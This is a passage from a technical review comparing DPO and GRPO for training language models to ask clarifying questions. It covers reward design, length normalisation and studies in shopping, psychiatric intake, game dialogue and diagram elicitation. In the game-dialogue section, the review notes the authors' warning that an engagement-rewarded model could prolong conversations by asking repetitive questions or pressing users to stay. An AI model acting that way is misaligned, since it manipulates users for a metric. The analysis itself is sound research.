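| GRPO | 0.926 | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 62.3% | 20.0% |
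| BACE | 0.940 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

GRPO had little room to improve on imitation and much more room to do worse. A policy that was always right and asked as many questions as the oracle would earn a reward of about 0.957, only 0.019 more than imitation.

One seed accounts for most of the drop in GRPO's average reward. After about 8,000 training cases, the policy from that seed largely stopped asking a second question. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed more, and its reward was 0.881. The other four seeds averaged about 0.937, almost the same as imitation. The published mean and spread imply that those four seeds answered correctly and on time in roughly 80% of two-question cases. On three-question cases, though, the spread is small enough that every seed must have done worse than imitation.

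Khebour and Krishnaswamy do not establish why this happened, but GRPO's scaling of advantages may explain it. Suppose two products remain after the first question. Three of the four attempts ask again and earn 0.8, while the fourth guesses. A correct guess earns 0.9 and gets an advantage of 1.73, while a wrong one earns −1.1 and gets −1.73. Guessing therefore has an average advantage of zero, even though it lowers the expected reward by 0.9. If guesses become more common within a group, GRPO begins to discourage them on average, but a run of correct guesses can still reinforce guessing. Once all four attempts stop after one question, the group contains no second question to reinforce.

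GRPO training was also short, with only 38 to 66 updates to the model, compared with about 5,700 for ArCHer and 28,000 for BACE. The four rewards in most groups were probably identical, because the imitation policy already handled most cases correctly, and GRPO gets no learning signal from identical rewards. More training might have repaired the policy or damaged it further.

The development and test results both suggest that one GRPO seed went wrong, but they are inconsistent about how. The published averages imply that one seed never asked a question on the separate development set of 960 cases. On the test set, every seed asked at least one question whenever it needed to.

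### Training only the choice to ask

In BACE (belief-aware critic with epistemic tracking), a frozen imitation model writes both a question and an answer at every turn. A second component, the chooser, estimates the eventual reward of each and picks the one with the higher estimate. Reinforcement learning changes only the chooser, so a bad decision to ask cannot damage the wording of later questions.

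A program also helps the chooser by removing products from the list as the customer replies. The chooser's prompt includes the remaining products, how many there are, the number of questions used, and how much uncertainty the proposed question should leave. For example, if two of eight possible products are medium and the customer says the size is medium, the chooser doesn't have to work out which two remain.

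Before reinforcement learning, Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained the chooser on 150 cases. At each point in these cases, they tried both answering immediately and asking one question first, twice each. This measures the value of both actions in the same situation, whereas GRPO estimates it from whichever conversations are sampled. The chooser then learned from about 11,000 cases of its own.

All five seeds ended at 0.940 or 0.941, and more than 99% of decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one product remained. This stability took a full pass of training. In shorter runs, the estimated values of asking and answering sometimes moved closer together, and one chooser alternated between asking in most cases and not asking at all.

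BACE did better than GRPO but only slightly better than imitation, which it beat by 0.002 in average reward. On the 48 hardest cases, BACE was right and on time in 27, and imitation in 23. Adding a chooser helped most clearly when the writer was weaker. An imitation model trained without synthetic cases earned 0.908, and a chooser raised this to 0.945 after only 2,000 cases.

GRPO and BACE also differ in their inputs, not just in which part of the model they train. GRPO had to work out the remaining products from the conversation, while BACE received them from a program. When Khebour and Krishnaswamy gave a trained chooser figures that ignored the customer's replies, 220 of its 690 decisions changed, nearly all in cases where only one product was left. Someone with those figures could write the same rule by hand. Giving GRPO the same list of remaining products would make the comparison fairer,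 but the experiment does not include that test.

The task also makes it unusually easy to decide whether to ask. When a request is clear, the list contains exactly one product, so the policy can use the list's length to determine whether a question is needed. Real assistants have to work out for themselves what a customer might mean, and customers may give vague or mistaken replies. Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge both limits.

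Their experiment also didn't include DPO, so it can't show whether preference pairs would have preserved the second question. GRPO's failure to improve on imitation also doesn't apply to tasks without a near-optimal oracle. For example, ordinary GRPO clearly improved on SFT in the medical consultations that Li and colleagues used to test question-level credit. The SFT examples there had left the policy far more to learn than the SIMMC oracle did.

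## What makes conversations longer or shorter after training

A policy that learns to ask questions may need more turns to finish a task and still write fewer tokens in total. Suppose someone wants a cover letter. One assistant writes a 600-token letter, gets feedback, and writes another of the same length, for 1,200 tokens over two turns. Another asks three 20-token questions in separate turns and then writes one 600-token letter, for 660 tokens over four turns.

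| Assistant | Turns | Average tokens per message | Total tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes first | 2 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Asks first | 4 | 165 | 660 |

Asking questions first doubles the number of turns but shortens the average response by almost three quarters, so the total length falls by 45%. Assistants trained with CollabLLM also asked more questions and used fewer tokens overall.

Training can also shorten whole trajectories while lengthening individual messages, so a developer who tracks only message length can be misled. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a four-billion-parameter agent that shops and looks things up on live websites. Over 80 rounds of training, the average number of steps per task fell from 14.0 to 8.9, and the average trajectory shrank from 10,900 tokens to 7,900. Individual messages grew longer. Those that summarised progress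 went from 332 to 542 tokens, and those that diagnosed an obstacle went from 273 to 440. Messages with none of the reasoning patterns the researchers searched for grew only from 282 to 325.

### How preference pairs can teach length

DPO adds up the log ratios of all the tokens in a response, so a small change repeated at every token has a larger effect in a longer response. Suppose the chosen reply has 400 tokens, the rejected reply has 100, and the reference model has a 1% chance of ending the message at each token. If training halves that chance, the log ratio rises by 1.32 for the long reply and falls by 0.19 for the short one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss drops from 0.693 to 0.620, even though the policy has only become less likely to end the message at each token.

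If the shorter reply is chosen, the same arithmetic trains the model toward shorter replies. DPO therefore has no fixed bias toward long or short replies, but it readily shifts the model toward whichever length is chosen more often.

Preference labels often seem to favour long replies. *λ-GRPO* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that much of the gain in reward during RLHF came from longer responses, without a comparable improvement in quality. That finding concerns learned reward models, but people and language models make the same kind of comparison when they label pairs for DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* treats length bias as a separate research topic.

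One remedy is to average over tokens. Two methods from about the same time as DPO do this, rank responses to align human feedback (RRHF) and preference ranking optimisation (PRO). For a better reply $y_w$ with $L_w$ tokens and a worse reply $y_l$ with $L_l$ tokens, the ranking part of the RRHF loss is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{L_l} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{L_w}\right).$$

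The loss reaches zero once the better reply has the higher average log probability per token. If every token in both replies becomes 1% more probable, the sum of the log probabilities rises four times as much for a 400-token reply as for a 100-token reply, but the averages rise equally. Averaging doesn't completely remove the effect of length. In the earlier example, halving the chance of stopping still raises the long reply's average and lowers the short reply's.

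For whole conversations, the corresponding step is to normalise by the number of turns, as DMPO does. But the policy should learn some differences in length. If the chosen conversation is longer because it contains a useful question, for example, the policy should learn to continue past the point where the rejected conversation stopped. It is safer to balance the data so that the chosen conversation is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the rejected one. DPO-CRP does this with some rejected examples that stop too early and others that ask one question too many.

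### Dividing by tokens in GRPO

GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt before it averages over the group. Suppose a group of two contains a correct attempt of 100 tokens and a wrong attempt of 400, with advantages of 1 and −1. Each token has a weight of 1/200 in the correct attempt and −1/800 in the wrong one. The long wrong attempt is therefore penalized much less per token than a short one would be.

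*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this division by length as a source of bias. The gradient of the expected reward multiplies each attempt's advantage by the gradient of its total log probability, a sum in which every token counts equally. Dividing by length changes those weights. The paper's corrected method, Dr. GRPO, removes this division. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, because that division distorts the balance between easy and hard tasks.

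DAPO, another correction, sums the loss over all tokens in the group and divides by the number of tokens. In the example, every token in both replies then has a weight of 1/500, with opposite signs for the correct and wrong replies. This makes the weights equal in size within a group, but tokens in a group of long replies still get less weight than tokens in a group of short ones. *λ-GRPO* calls both corrections partial and proposes learning the token weights instead.

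The usual account is that GRPO makes correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the second effect in a related fine-tuning method, which produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when trained on correct ones alone. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO left correct answers to school mathematics problems at about 212 tokens and lengthened wrong ones from 281 to 295. That comparison covers only 100 problems, so the 5% increase is weak evidence by itself.

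It is less clear that dividing by length makes replies longer overall. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if long replies succeeded as often as short ones, the average advantage at each length would be zero and would stay zero after the division. The division would change which lengths go with success and failure, but it would put little pressure on average length. In practice, wrong answers tend to be longer, as they already were in *R²PO* before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning would then push replies to be shorter, and dividing by length weakens that push.

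*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training sets lengthen responses because failures outnumber successes. But a rare success also gets a larger advantage. In a group with one success and three failures, the success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so the number of failures alone can't explain the longer responses. Harder problems may also need more reasoning.

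*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tested whether the length bias explained its results from training on successes or failures alone. The performance trends stayed the same with the corrected objective. So a length bias does not necessarily explain a difference in accuracy, even when both appear in the same run.

### Dividing by turns

Conversations add another possible division. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play Minecraft by switching between high-level commands and individual key presses. If trajectory $i$ has $T_i$ turns and turn $t$ has $L_{i,t}$ tokens, their version of GRPO maximises

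$$\sum_{i,\,t,\,\ell} \frac{c_{i,t,\ell}}{G\,T_i\,L_{i,t}}$$

minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The sum covers every token that the policy wrote in the group's $G$ trajectories, and $c_{i,t,\ell}$ is the clipped advantage term for one token. With an advantage of 1, each turn has a weight of 0.5 in a two-turn conversation and 0.17 in a six-turn one. With an advantage of −1, the weights are the same size but negative. Each turn of a short success therefore gets more credit than each turn of a long one, and a long failure gets less blame per turn than a short one.

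In the original group of four jacket conversations, this cuts the credit for A's second question from 0.95 to 0.32, because A has three turns. D's only turn is a wrong answer, so that turn keeps its full −0.95. The update still favours asking, but less strongly.

The division can do more harm when a question leads either to a quick success or to a long, confused conversation. Suppose the assistant opens with either "Which one?" or "Left rail or right rail?", and each leads to a right answer half the time. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and asking questions doesn't lower the reward.

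| Opening question | Result | Turns | Credit for the question, divided by turns | Credit without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which one?" | Right | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| "Which one?" | Wrong | 6 | −0.17 | −1 |
| "Left rail or right rail?" | Right | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| "Left rail or right rail?" | Wrong | 3 | −0.33 | −1 |

The two opening questions are equally successful, but with the division, the credits for "Which one?" add up to 0.33 and those for the question about the rail add up to zero. The policy would learn to prefer the vague "Which one?" because its failures take so many turns that each turn receives only a small penalty. Without the division, the credits for both questions add up to zero.

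In OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues do not divide a trajectory's weight by its number of turns, arguing that this would weaken the signal on harder tasks, which need more steps. They still average over tokens within each message, so every message has the same weight regardless of length, and a six-turn trajectory has three times the weight of a two-turn one.

The agent's trajectories still became shorter, so weighting every turn equally doesn't necessarily make a policy take more turns. Better performance may explain the shorter trajectories, since an agent can stop once it finishes a task. Its average success rate on three web benchmarks was 52.0% after SFT and 68.4% after GRPO. The comparison with He and colleagues can't isolate the effect of the division, because the two projects also use different models, tasks and rewards.

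### Which kind of length the reward charges for

Penalizing each question and penalizing each token can favor opposite behaviors. At 0.1 per question, the assistant that asks three questions before writing the cover letter loses 0.3, and the one that writes immediately loses nothing. At 0.0005 per token, the rate CollabLLM uses for code and mathematics, the first assistant loses 0.33 and the second, which ends up writing two full letters, loses 0.60. A developer who wants to save the user's time has to decide whether answering three short questions takes longer than reading an unwanted letter.

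He and colleagues aim to maximise success minus a constant times the total number of tokens in the trajectory. This favours one high-level command over a long series of key presses when both would work.

Discounting is another way to favour early endings, but it works as intended only if failures don't receive negative rewards. With a discount of 5% per turn, a right answer worth 1 falls to 0.90 after two questions. A wrong answer worth −1 also shrinks, to −0.90 after two questions and −0.60 after ten, so a policy that is likely to fail gets a higher return by stalling. A fixed penalty of 0.1 per question avoids this, because a wrong answer after ten questions is then worth −2.

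Turn limits shape what the policy can learn at all. Yang and colleagues trained versions of their web agent with different limits and tested them with 30 steps:

| Limit during training | Success, Online-Mind2Web | Success, DeepShop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| 15 steps | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| 30 steps | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| 15 steps, then 30 | 67.0% | 64.0% |

The 10-step limit did worst on both benchmarks, which contain many long tasks. A policy can't learn the later part of a task if every training episode ends before reaching it. The differences among the other three rows are small, and Online-Mind2Web has only 300 tasks, so these results are weak evidence about which schedule is best.

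Limits and penalties can also stop a policy from asking enough questions. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping experiment, which subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each question, the policy in one GRPO run mostly stopped asking a second question. But a developer can reduce the number of questions without adding a penalty by crediting good ones more precisely in training, as PCQC did in medical consultations.

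### Rewarding the assistant for keeping the user talking

For some products, a longer conversation is part of the goal. In *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained characters for an online game to hold open-ended conversations. They first fine-tuned a user simulator on conversations between players and game characters. Before each reply, the simulator writes a marker to continue or end the conversation, and the probability of the ending marker determines the reward.

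If that probability is $P$, the reward for the character's latest message is

$$1 - \min(2\alpha P,\ 1).$$

At the start of training, $\alpha$ is 1, so a 10% chance of leaving gives a reward of 0.8 and a 50% chance gives a reward of 0. Every ten training steps, $\alpha$ rises by 0.02, which makes the simulated user slightly harder to please. After fine-tuning, the simulator's conversation lengths correlated at 0.74 with those of real users in the same situations, up from −0.46 before, so the reward has some basis in how people behaved.

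This reward would work badly for a shop. A customer who learns that the jacket is a medium may leave satisfied, and the correct answer would then receive zero. Asking a question would keep the customer in the conversation and could receive almost 1, even if the assistant didn't need the information.

Peng and colleagues' method, AT-GRPO (adaptive tree-based GRPO), also credits early messages for what happens later. At each turn, the policy samples eight replies. For each one, it explores a small tree of possible continuations, up to five turns deep at the start of a ten-turn conversation and shallower towards the end. The score of a reply is 30% its own reward and 70% the average reward at the ends of its branches. The eight scores then form a GRPO group.

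In one example, a player says they wish the world would blow up tomorrow. The character trained with ordinary GRPO makes a joke, and the measured risk that the player will leave is 0.14. The AT-GRPO character asks what happened, and the risk is higher, at 0.22. Four messages later, the player has left the joking character, while the risk for the other has fallen to 0.17. Peng and colleagues chose this example, but it shows how looking ahead can favour a question that carries a higher risk at first.

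The table gives the average number of exchanges for a 14-billion-parameter model with the simulated user:

| Test conversations | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game characters | 3.91 | 4.11 | 5.23 |
| LCCC (Chinese) | 3.60 | 3.81 | 4.44 |
| DailyDialog (English) | 2.54 | 2.67 | 3.40 |

Ordinary GRPO lengthened conversations only slightly. When Peng and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, combining rewards across the tree produced the largest increase, from 4.53 to 5.23 exchanges. A reward for engagement therefore affects length more when early messages also receive credit for their later effects.

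Longer conversations were not clearly more engaging. Five human experts held 20 conversations with each model without knowing which model they were using. Conversations averaged 4.53 exchanges with the SFT model and 4.95 with AT-GRPO, but the experts rated the two models almost equally engaging (2.79 and 2.77 out of 4). GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated AT-GRPO as more engaging. Peng and colleagues warn that a policy could prolong conversations by asking repetitive questions or pressing users to stay. The human ratings are a reason to take that warning seriously.

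### Sixty turns of psychiatric intake

Rewarding thoroughness can also lead to long conversations. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to interview new patients, suggest diagnoses and plan initial care. They used GRPO with a simulated patient who reveals some facts only when asked directly or once the model has built trust.

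The reward can penalize stopping too soon more than it penalizes even a very long interview. A language model grades the consultation's clinical quality, which can earn up to 3 points. Settling on a diagnosis too early can lower the reward by 2 points, and missing a critical question can lower it by 1.5. Length carries no penalty until the thirtieth turn. The penalty then rises from 0.1 to 1.0 by the fortieth turn and stays there.

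In the main test, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, each with both the trained model and the original model under the same instructions. With no turn limit, the trained model took a median of 60 turns and a maximum of 165, while the original model took a median of 8. In simulation, the trained model took a median of 16 turns on the same scenarios.

Training in simulation thus did little to predict how long the interviews with people would be. The psychiatrists may have revealed information more slowly, but the human study also used a different interface, and Schmidgall and colleagues did not separate the two effects. At 60 turns, the model was well past the point where the training penalty stops growing, so the penalty would not have discouraged it from continuing.

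The longer interviews also received better ratings. A separate panel of psychiatrists scored the trained model higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. Its clinical skills averaged 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.32 for the original model, with some of the largest gains in taking a medical history and reviewing symptoms. But scenarios with more added turns did not clearly show larger gains (correlation 0.18, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.43).

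The extra questions may still have helped despite that result. A model may need many more than eight turns to take a psychiatric history, even if the difference between 50 and 70 matters little. The correlation mostly reflects how gains varied among interviews that were already much longer than the original model's. Still, it means these results aren't evidence that each added turn brings a predictable improvement. The psychiatrists who played patients gave the two models similar scores on a questionnaire about the consultation (3.01 and 2.79, a difference that could be due to chance). Real patients might not stay for 60 turns.

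*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether extra turns help. It turned 1,387 cases from medical examinations and case reports into consultations with a simulated patient, and varied how many turns the model could use. A higher limit made the model's questions more relevant, but diagnostic accuracy usually levelled off after 6 to 12 turns. Only HuatuoGPT, a medical model, continued to benefit much from longer consultations.

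On 60 difficult cases, they compared five models with three resident physicians who used the same interface:

| Doctor | Correct diagnosis | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Resident physicians, average | 48.3% | 7.3 |
| Models, average | 26.7% | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek | 25.0% | 16.0 |
| HuatuoGPT | 25.0% | 5.3 |

DeepSeek and HuatuoGPT did equally well with very different numbers of turns, so neither more turns nor fewer turns were enough to improve results. Mohamed and colleagues also examined 943 wrong diagnoses from three models. In 40% of them, the model hedged or gave general advice about further tests, sometimes after it had gathered enough evidence. In 30%, it never asked the few questions that the reviewers considered decisive. Extra turns can help with missing questions only if the model can identify what to ask, and they do little for a model that can't commit to an answer. These models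 had no training on the benchmark, so training that improved their questions could move the plateau.

### Does one family make conversations longer?

GRPO's association with length comes largely from the length of single responses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes that the responses of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept getting longer during GRPO training. Longer responses don't imply more turns with a user. The division by response length that may have contributed to this growth also appears in several open-source versions of PPO, so it isn't specific to group-relative methods.

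GRPO reduced the number of steps in web tasks and increased the number of turns in game conversations and psychiatric interviews, in line with what success required in each. DPO shortened successful games of 20 Questions when its preference pairs favoured informative questions. In the SpeakRL experiment, DPO and GRPO shortened conversations by almost the same amount. These results do not show that either family of methods inherently produces longer conversations.

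The form of the training signal can still matter when length carries a small penalty. As with the jacket conversations, a preference label doesn't record how small the penalty is. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies the penalty when every answer in the group is right.

Both methods can therefore push a successful policy towards fewer questions more strongly than the size of the fee warrants. In DPO this can happen whenever the data contains pairs that differ only by the fee, whereas in GRPO it becomes more common as the policy improves and more groups contain only right answers. Dr. GRPO avoids the problem because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With preference pairs, a developer could leave out these pairs or use a loss such as REFUEL's, which fits the size of the reward difference.

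## Experiments that compare the two families directly

A fair comparison of DPO and GRPO changes only the form of the training signal. Both methods should have the same starting model, training tasks, reward, number of sampled conversations and computing budget, and the experimenters should tune both with equal care. Each method also needs several runs because results vary between runs.

These conditions can conflict. In the shopping experiment, Khebour and Krishnaswamy gave every reinforcement learning method about 11,000 cases. GRPO played each case four times and took the most actions in the simulated shop, about 58,000, compared with 18,000 for ArCHer and 22,000 for BACE. But it needed the least computing time, 3.5 GPU-hours, compared with 5.2 for ArCHer and at least 18 for BACE.

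Equal tuning is also hard to define. Both families have a setting $\beta$ that keeps the policy near the reference model, but in DPO it multiplies the log ratios inside the loss, while in GRPO it sets the weight of a separate penalty relative to the standardised advantages. Using the same value for both therefore doesn't keep the two policies equally close to the reference model. Most comparisons also train DPO on recorded conversations and GRPO on new ones, so the two methods differ on both dimensions of the earlier four-way table.

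### Asking what a diagram should look like

*Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports turn counts for Qwen3-8B trained with methods from both families on the same clarification task, which is to find out what scientific diagram a user wants. A language model that has the specification of a real diagram plays the user and starts with a bare request. Qwen3-8B asks questions until it decides that it knows enough, and then writes a full description for an image generator.

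The reward for a question is the information gained from the reply. Sun and colleagues describe a diagram by attributes such as its layout, colours and number of components, and use 1,000 published diagrams to estimate how common each value is. When a reply settles an attribute, the reward increases by that attribute's entropy. For example, if four layouts were equally common, settling the layout would add 2 bits. If 95% of diagrams used one arrow style and 5% used another, settling the arrow style would add only 0.29 bits. Adding these amounts assumes the attributes are independent.

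This reward arrives as soon as the user replies, so the experiment doesn't test whether either method can credit a question that only helps several turns later. It does clearly compare how the two methods use the same scores.

For each recorded conversation history, several models proposed the next question, and the simulated user answered each proposal. SFT trained on the best question in each group of proposals, and DPO trained on the best paired with the worst. Offline GRPO standardised the rewards within each group and applied GRPO's clipped objective, without sampling new questions. A fourth run, online GRPO, began with SFT and then sampled questions from the model being trained. Every method also included SFT on writing the final description.

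| Training | Questions | Turns | Information, bits | Bits after 1 turn | Bits after 10 turns | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Recorded | 17.1 | 94.3 | 12.6 | 90.5 | 13 |
| DPO | Recorded | 21.5 | 111.3 | 13.9 | 90.7 | 15 |
| Offline GRPO | Recorded | 20.3 | 120.5 | 10.4 | 99.1 | 28.5 |
| Online GRPO | Newly sampled | 22.0 | 115.8 | 7.8 | 88.4 | 93 |

The model trained with offline GRPO gathered 8% more information than the one trained with DPO, in slightly fewer turns. Both runs used the same starting model, set of scored questions, learning rate and number of passes through the data, so this is the most closely matched comparison in the literature on clarifying questions. But the penalty differed (0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for GRPO), and offline GRPO took almost twice as long to train.

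DPO also used much less of the data. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a group of eight questions could form 28 pairs, but DPO used only one. Its lower score therefore reflects the six unused questions as well as the missing information about the size of the reward gaps. A stronger test would have given DPO more pairs from each group.

The printed example also suggests why the extra questions could help. Five of the eight questions ask, in slightly different words, what scientific concept the diagram should illustrate. Their rewards are 16.83, 13.91, 10.56, 8.21 and 6.78, so much of the score seems to depend on how the simulated user happened to reply. The other three questions earned 4.09, 1.32 and 0. DPO trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring of the five similar questions to the question that earned 0, which appears to repeat what the assistant had just asked.

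GRPO's standardisation gives the five similar questions advantages of 1.65, 1.12, 0.52, 0.09 and −0.17. Their average is 0.64, so the policy learns to ask about the concept, and some of the luck cancels out. The question about the diagram's overall visual structure, which scored 4.09, gets −0.66. DPO does not train on that comparison between two reasonable questions.

The DPO-trained model gained more from its first question, and the two models were almost level after five turns, but by the tenth turn the offline GRPO model was 8.4 bits ahead. This may be because learning to avoid useless questions is enough early on, when almost any sensible question reveals something, but helps less once the obvious questions have been asked.

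Sun and colleagues don't report repeated runs, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea of the variation. They trained offline GRPO twice more, once on conversations with a vague simulated user and once on conversations with a user who added irrelevant remarks. The resulting models gathered 117.1 and 115.8 bits in 22.1 and 19.7 turns, respectively. Sun and colleagues describe these results as comparable or nearly identical to the original 120.5 bits. By that standard, offline and online GRPO also did equally well, but DPO's shortfall of 9.2 bits is about twice the larger of the two models' differences from the original.

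The effect on the finished diagrams depended on the image generator. Judges compared the diagrams from these four models and four prompted baselines in pairs:

| Image generator | Judge | DPO, share won | Offline GRPO, share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | People | 59% | 68% |
| First | GPT-5 | 56% | 69% |
| Second | People | 57% | 61% |
| Second | GPT-5 | 54% | 55% |

Offline GRPO had a clear advantage with the first generator, but its advantage with the second was small enough to be due to chance. On a separate set of automatic measures, offline GRPO scored 0.76 out of 1 and DPO scored 0.74.

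The turn counts don't show that either family makes conversations longer. DPO averaged 21.5 turns, which is between the averages of the two GRPO runs, and those differ by only 1.7 turns. Changing the reward had a much larger effect. When Sun and colleagues gave every attribute the same reward instead of its entropy, offline GRPO produced conversations of 13.6 turns and gathered only 97.1 bits. Length also varied with the user. The original offline GRPO model took 24.1 turns with a simulated novice and 17.3 with ten human participants.

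None of these rewards penalized asking a question, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether either method can teach a model to stop asking. SFT produced the shortest conversations of the four main runs, but it also left the most information uncollected. The SFT model gained only 3.8 bits after the tenth turn, while the other three gained more than 20.

Online GRPO took more than three times as long as offline GRPO without gathering more information. Sun and colleagues argue that pretrained language models already know how to ask such questions, so the recorded proposals resemble what the policy would produce. The immediate reward probably matters too. New conversations helped in the ACT and REFUEL experiments, where the result depended on how the model used later replies. The comparison of signal and source is incomplete without a run of DPO on newly sampled questions.

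### Weighting recorded conversations by their rewards

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, introduce two methods that use numerical rewards without sampling new conversations. The first, Refit, is SFT with each recorded conversation weighted by its reward. It maximises the average of

$$R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(r_t\mid h_t)$$

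over the recorded conversations. If the rewards are never negative, this quantity plus a constant is a lower bound on the new policy's expected reward, so raising it raises the guaranteed minimum.

The proof starts from a standard correction for old data. Let $u$ be a recorded conversation's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Multiplying each recorded reward by $u$ gives the new policy's expected reward. Mukherjee and colleagues replace $u$ with $1+\log u$, which is never larger than $u$. The two are equal when $u=1$, but when $u=10$, $1+\log u$ is about 3.3. The bound therefore becomes less informative as the policy moves away from the data.

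The second method, Swift, standardises the rewards of several conversations about the same task, as GRPO does, and uses the results as weights. If three conversations earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, Refit imitates all three with similar weights. Swift gives them weights of 1, 0 and −1, so it imitates the first, ignores the second and makes the third less likely. The lower bound no longer holds, because some weights are negative. Swift's loss is simpler than GRPO's because it omits the probability ratios and clipping.

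The experiments start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and use three recorded conversations per task. Every conversation has exactly three steps, so the experiments cannot show how the methods affect conversation length. The reward is an overall quality rating from GPT-4o. In the clarification experiments, the assistant may ask questions about a school-level science problem before answering.

Mukherjee and colleagues compare their methods with two forms of DPO that use the same recorded data. StepDPO, which is based on ACT, learns from a better and a worse message at each step. Plain DPO trains the model to answer immediately, so it shows what is possible without a conversation. StepDPO is the relevant comparison here. The ± values are standard errors, and the ratings are out of 10.

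| Training | OpenBookQA, accuracy | OpenBookQA, rating | SciQA, accuracy | SciQA, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% ± 4 | 4.89 | 6% ± 3 | 5.47 |
| Plain DPO | 10% ± 4 | 4.27 | 8% ± 4 | 4.44 |
| StepDPO | 20% ± 6 | 4.27 | 8% ± 4 | 4.70 |
| Refit | 28% ± 6 | 4.55 | 24% ± 6 | 5.03 |
| Swift | 24% ± 6 | 4.67 | 26% ± 6 | 4.63 |

The standard errors imply that each test set had 50 questions. On OpenBookQA, Swift therefore answered 12 correctly and StepDPO answered 10, which is no real difference. On SciQA, Swift answered 13 correctly and StepDPO answered 4, a gap less likely to be due to chance.

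Even so, these results are weak evidence about clarification. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25% right, and no method did clearly better than that. Swift scored 68% on OpenBookQA in the related reasoning test, without clarifying questions. The exam problems are complete as written, so a user has little to clarify. In both experiments, the untrained model also got a higher quality rating than any trained model, even though training used that rating as the reward.

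The results also do not show a benefit from comparing rewards within a group. Refit, which uses the raw rewards, answered 26 of the 100 questions correctly across the two sets, and Swift answered 25.

Swift's advantage over StepDPO is much clearer in the reasoning experiments, where a scripted teacher asks the model to solve a problem, think further and give a final answer. Swift was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons. With the model's hidden reasoning turned off, for example, it answered 76.6% of OpenBookQA questions correctly, while StepDPO answered 51.7%. The exception was on MathDial, a set of mathematics tutoring problems, where StepDPO scored 20.7% and Swift 9.7%, also with hidden reasoning off.

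Mukherjee and colleagues attribute these gains to using the full reward, which DPO reduces to a choice between two replies. The results of another of their baselines, STaR-GATE, cast doubt on this explanation. STaR-GATE applies SFT to only the highest-scoring conversations, so it also loses the size of the rewards, yet it beat StepDPO in eight of the 12 reasoning comparisons and tied in one.

### How pairs can damage a policy

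Part of StepDPO's problem may be that it disrupted the model's usual way of replying. In half of the reasoning tests, the prompt told the model to write its reasoning between special tags before answering. On ARC, a set of science questions, the untrained model used the tags 75% of the time. It used them 98% of the time after training with Swift, but only 8% after StepDPO. StepDPO models also rarely used the tags on the other three sets of exam questions, at rates of 5% to 12%.

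DPO allows this kind of drift because its loss depends on the gap between the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies. Suppose training lowers the log probability of the chosen reply by 1 and that of the rejected reply by 3. The gap has grown by 2, so the loss falls, even though the chosen reply is now 37% as likely as before. The lost probability has gone to other replies, and the pair provides no information about whether those are good.

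*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes the same mechanism in a model that adjusts sound through conversation and must follow a strict output format. Training with offline DPO produced outputs that broke the format when the penalty for diverging from the reference model was low, while training with online GRPO produced outputs that followed it 100% of the time even with no penalty. Very high penalties could also prevent a model from following the format.

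The experiment tried $\beta$ values of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for both methods. In the standard DPO loss, $\beta$ multiplies the gradient, so a value of 0 would stop training, whereas in GRPO it removes only the KL penalty. Comparing each method at its best setting would therefore be fairer than comparing them at the same one.

The audio comparison also changes the source of the data. Online GRPO samples its own outputs, so if a malformed output scores badly, training can correct it as soon as it appears. The reasoning tests suggest that sampling new conversations isn't the only protection against malformed outputs, since Refit, Swift and STaR-GATE all kept using the tags after training on recorded conversations. These three methods directly raise the probability of good conversations, whereas DPO raises it only relative to the probability of bad ones.

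Instability also arises outside conversation. *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop study, compares DPO, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO, which also learns from chosen and rejected examples), GRPO, and GRPO with an added imitation loss. The policy moves across a gridworld in one task and shares control of a racing car in the other. Both tasks require planning many steps ahead, but neither involves a user with missing information.

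The first finding is that DPO and CPO can make a policy worse when they lack valid negative examples. This could happen in a clarification task if the model asks a good question in the rejected conversation before failing, as it did in one of the jacket conversations.

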